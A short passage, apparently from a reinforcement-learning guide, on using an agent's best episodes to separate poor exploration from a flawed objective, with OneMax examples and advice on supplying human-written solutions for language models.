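The comparison works best in environments without randomness, where repeating the same actions gives the same result. In random environments, the best episode may just be lucky. An agent that chooses λ = 1 in the last state of OneMax needs 171 evaluations on average, but in 1,000 attempts it will almost certainly finish at least once after a single evaluation. That gap is unrelated to how well the agent learns. Many more runs of the same policy show whether a promising episode's result was typical.

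A small gap can also result from a bad objective. If the designer ranks episodes by training return, an agent that already has the policy its reward favours will show little room for improvement, which will look like poor exploration. Ranking the same episodes by task performance helps to distinguish a bad objective from poor exploration. If the episodes that did best at the task consistently have lower training returns than ordinary ones, the rewards or the discount factor are probably at fault.

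When even the best episodes are poor, the designer may be able to compute the best policy for a smaller version of the task, as is possible for OneMax. For a language model, sampling many more answers to a few prompts may produce a correct one. If it doesn't, a person can write a solution, check that the grader accepts it, and supply it as good experience.
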